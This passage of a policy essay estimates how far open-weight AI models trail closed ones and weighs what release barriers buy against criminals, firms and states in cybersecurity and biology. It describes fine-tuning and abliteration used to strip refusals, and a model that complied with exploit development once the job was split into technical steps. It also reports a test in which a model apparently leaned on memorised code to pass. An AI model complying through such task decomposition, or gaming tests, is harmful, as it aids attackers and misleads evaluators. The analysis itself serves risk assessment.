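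CAISI's measure is more useful for judging a barrier because it shows how long a closed model stays ahead of any model people can freely alter. Epoch's scores show a similar delay when measured this way. The first open model to outscore GPT-5 appears to have been Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out.

Epoch's main figure also relies on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher actual score raises the average lag from four months to six.

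The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics tests that CAISI used, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Epoch thinks open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to run open models, and those companies may run them badly.

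A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scores 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time already scored 60. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text answers. It did much worse at cyberattacks. The British and American institutes report in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it never gained full control of the target in 41 tests of attacks on Chrome's code, while the leading closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

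AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on at least one of Anthropic's tests, building complete Chrome exploits almost as often. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 harder tasks, on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

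Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest a longer lag. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress eight months earlier, in GPT-5.2. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a separate test of finding planted flaws, code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this casts doubt on the test more than on the comparison between open and closed models.

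Another company, A Security, avoided the memory problem by building new web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that both matched or beat all five closed models in the test, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test did not include Anthropic's models.

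Overall, the evidence supports an estimate of roughly four to eight months' delay from a barrier on a leading closed model. The delay could be longer in fields where open developers have not tried to catch up, and shorter where they have.

### Distillation

The lag might be longer if developers could not train on the outputs of each other's models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers systematically.

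Allegations about particular models are weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on cyberattacks. Closed models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from. Moonshot may also not have trained Kimi K3 for those tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for them, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

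Anthropic's report is the most specific, and a company can count exchanges and accounts in its own records. But outsiders cannot check those records, and the records do not show how much the answers improved any model. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example. That is plenty for teaching a capable model to reason or write code, but the developer would still have to build that model first.

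In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot take them past it. If he is right, barriers around American weights will not change the lag much, because distillation needs only a model's answers. An encrypted release could make distillation easier. A developer can spot thousands of suspicious accounts on its own servers, but it cannot see what a customer asks inside a private enclave, so it could only cap the number of answers.

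Policy could also deliberately shorten the lag. Hedlin suggests that developers of closed models sell American open-weight developers the right to train on those models' answers. That would help American firms compete with Chinese ones, but it would also sooner put similar capabilities into models that anyone can alter.

### What malicious fine-tuning adds

These estimates mostly describe models as their developers published them. CAISI did not test versions without refusals, and AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. An attacker who fine-tunes an open model for one purpose might close more of the gap.

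Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could do by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make it better at biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cyberattacks, they had it practise on hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find hidden text.

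The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 and judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields. Even expert fine-tuning therefore did not close a gap of almost four months. The altered model was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

The study set a good standard for testing an open model before release, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is now old. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and Kimi K2.6, released eight months later, scores 151.6. A stronger model might be more dangerous after fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning added no more capability than it did to gpt-oss.

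No developer appears to have published an equally thorough study of an open model released in 2026. The closest substitute is Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3, which left most of the model's normal abilities intact. It shows that an attacker can alter a model this way and lose little performance, but not how much skill further training could add.

Attackers may not need to alter a model to use it for cyberattacks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an exploit when the job was presented as a series of technical steps. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Preventing fine-tuning would have changed little in these cases, because the models already complied as published.

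### The laboratory trial

Biology also requires practical skill, which a model can describe but not supply. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models.

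| Result | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

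The trial is the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, and it suggests that models from mid-2025 did not make many of them competent virologists. It does not establish what models from late 2026 would do. Few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might benefit more from a model that fills specific gaps in their knowledge.

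If a lack of manual skill stops most people, keeping a model away from them adds little protection for now. Restricting access would protect more if newer models could guide someone through mistakes in the lab.

### Casual users, criminals, firms and states

Casual users face the longest delay because they need a model that runs on a home computer and one that someone else has already altered. A lock can stop them until a more capable person publishes an unlocked copy, and an encrypted release can stop them until an open equivalent appears. Equally good models then take time to become small enough to run at home. According to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A barrier on a leading model might therefore keep casual users from getting a model of similar general ability for most of a year.

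Criminals can rent larger machines, so they only have to wait until an open model with the abilities they want is released. The cost of running it hardly slows them. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with comparable closed models, and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal group that wanted the abilities of a new closed model would therefore wait about four to eight months, unless it could misuse the hosted version sooner.

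Many criminals may not need the newest abilities. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal hacking does not depend on any single difficult task. A model run privately, without guardrails, could help gangs write hacking tools, break into networks and spread through them. Barriers around better models would not delay this, since GLM-5.2 is already public.

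Firms may hold off extracting a protected model for years because they fear a lawsuit, but they can lawfully build products on a competing open model a few months after the protected one is released. Against firms, barriers therefore protect the developer's revenue for much longer than they keep a capability off the market.

States can use all four routes. A leading intelligence service could attack the hardware or steal the weights, and no public evidence shows how long either would take. A country with strong AI developers of its own might gain only a few months by doing either. Amodei fears that a government will train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Barriers on another country's model would not prevent this, though limits on chip sales might slow it. A state with few chips and no leading developer would probably wait for an open model, as criminals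 do, although the state could pay experts to fine-tune the model.

### What a few months are worth

A delay is useful if defenders can use it to do something that attackers cannot undo. The best example is software, where AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can, in its account, find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

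Anthropic tried to create such a period with Mythos Preview by giving the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was partly because the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack. The programme cost more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which also notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In 2025, by contrast, reports of flaws found by AI mostly came in single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

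Users are protected from a flaw only once they install the repair. Browsers usually update themselves within weeks, so a four-month delay leaves time to protect most people. Hospital equipment may wait much longer. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, one critic of open release points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If an organisation updates its machines evenly over a 12-month cycle, a four-month delay is long enough to update a third of them, and an eight-month delay two-thirds.

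Fixes can also help attackers, because open-source developers often publish them in the code before users receive the update, and anyone can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Now that an open model can do this, a barrier on the next closed model will not help, and software makers will have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

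If open models stay four to eight months behind closed ones, defenders can use each new closed model to search for flaws before most attackers have anything as good. This advantage depends on continued access to the closed models. Large companies in a programme like Glasswing may have that access, but a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

Preparing for biological attacks usually takes longer. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, even though the vaccine's makers knew which virus to target. Defenders who learn that an AI model can help design viruses do not know which virus an attacker might choose, so they cannot simply start making the right vaccine.

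A delay of a few months might be enough to buy protective equipment or carry out existing plans for checking orders of synthetic DNA, but it is not enough to build new vaccine factories or improve ventilation across a country. A delay of several years would require every developer able to publish a comparable model to keep it closed or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Even then, the delay would last only until someone distilled or stole one of the closed models.
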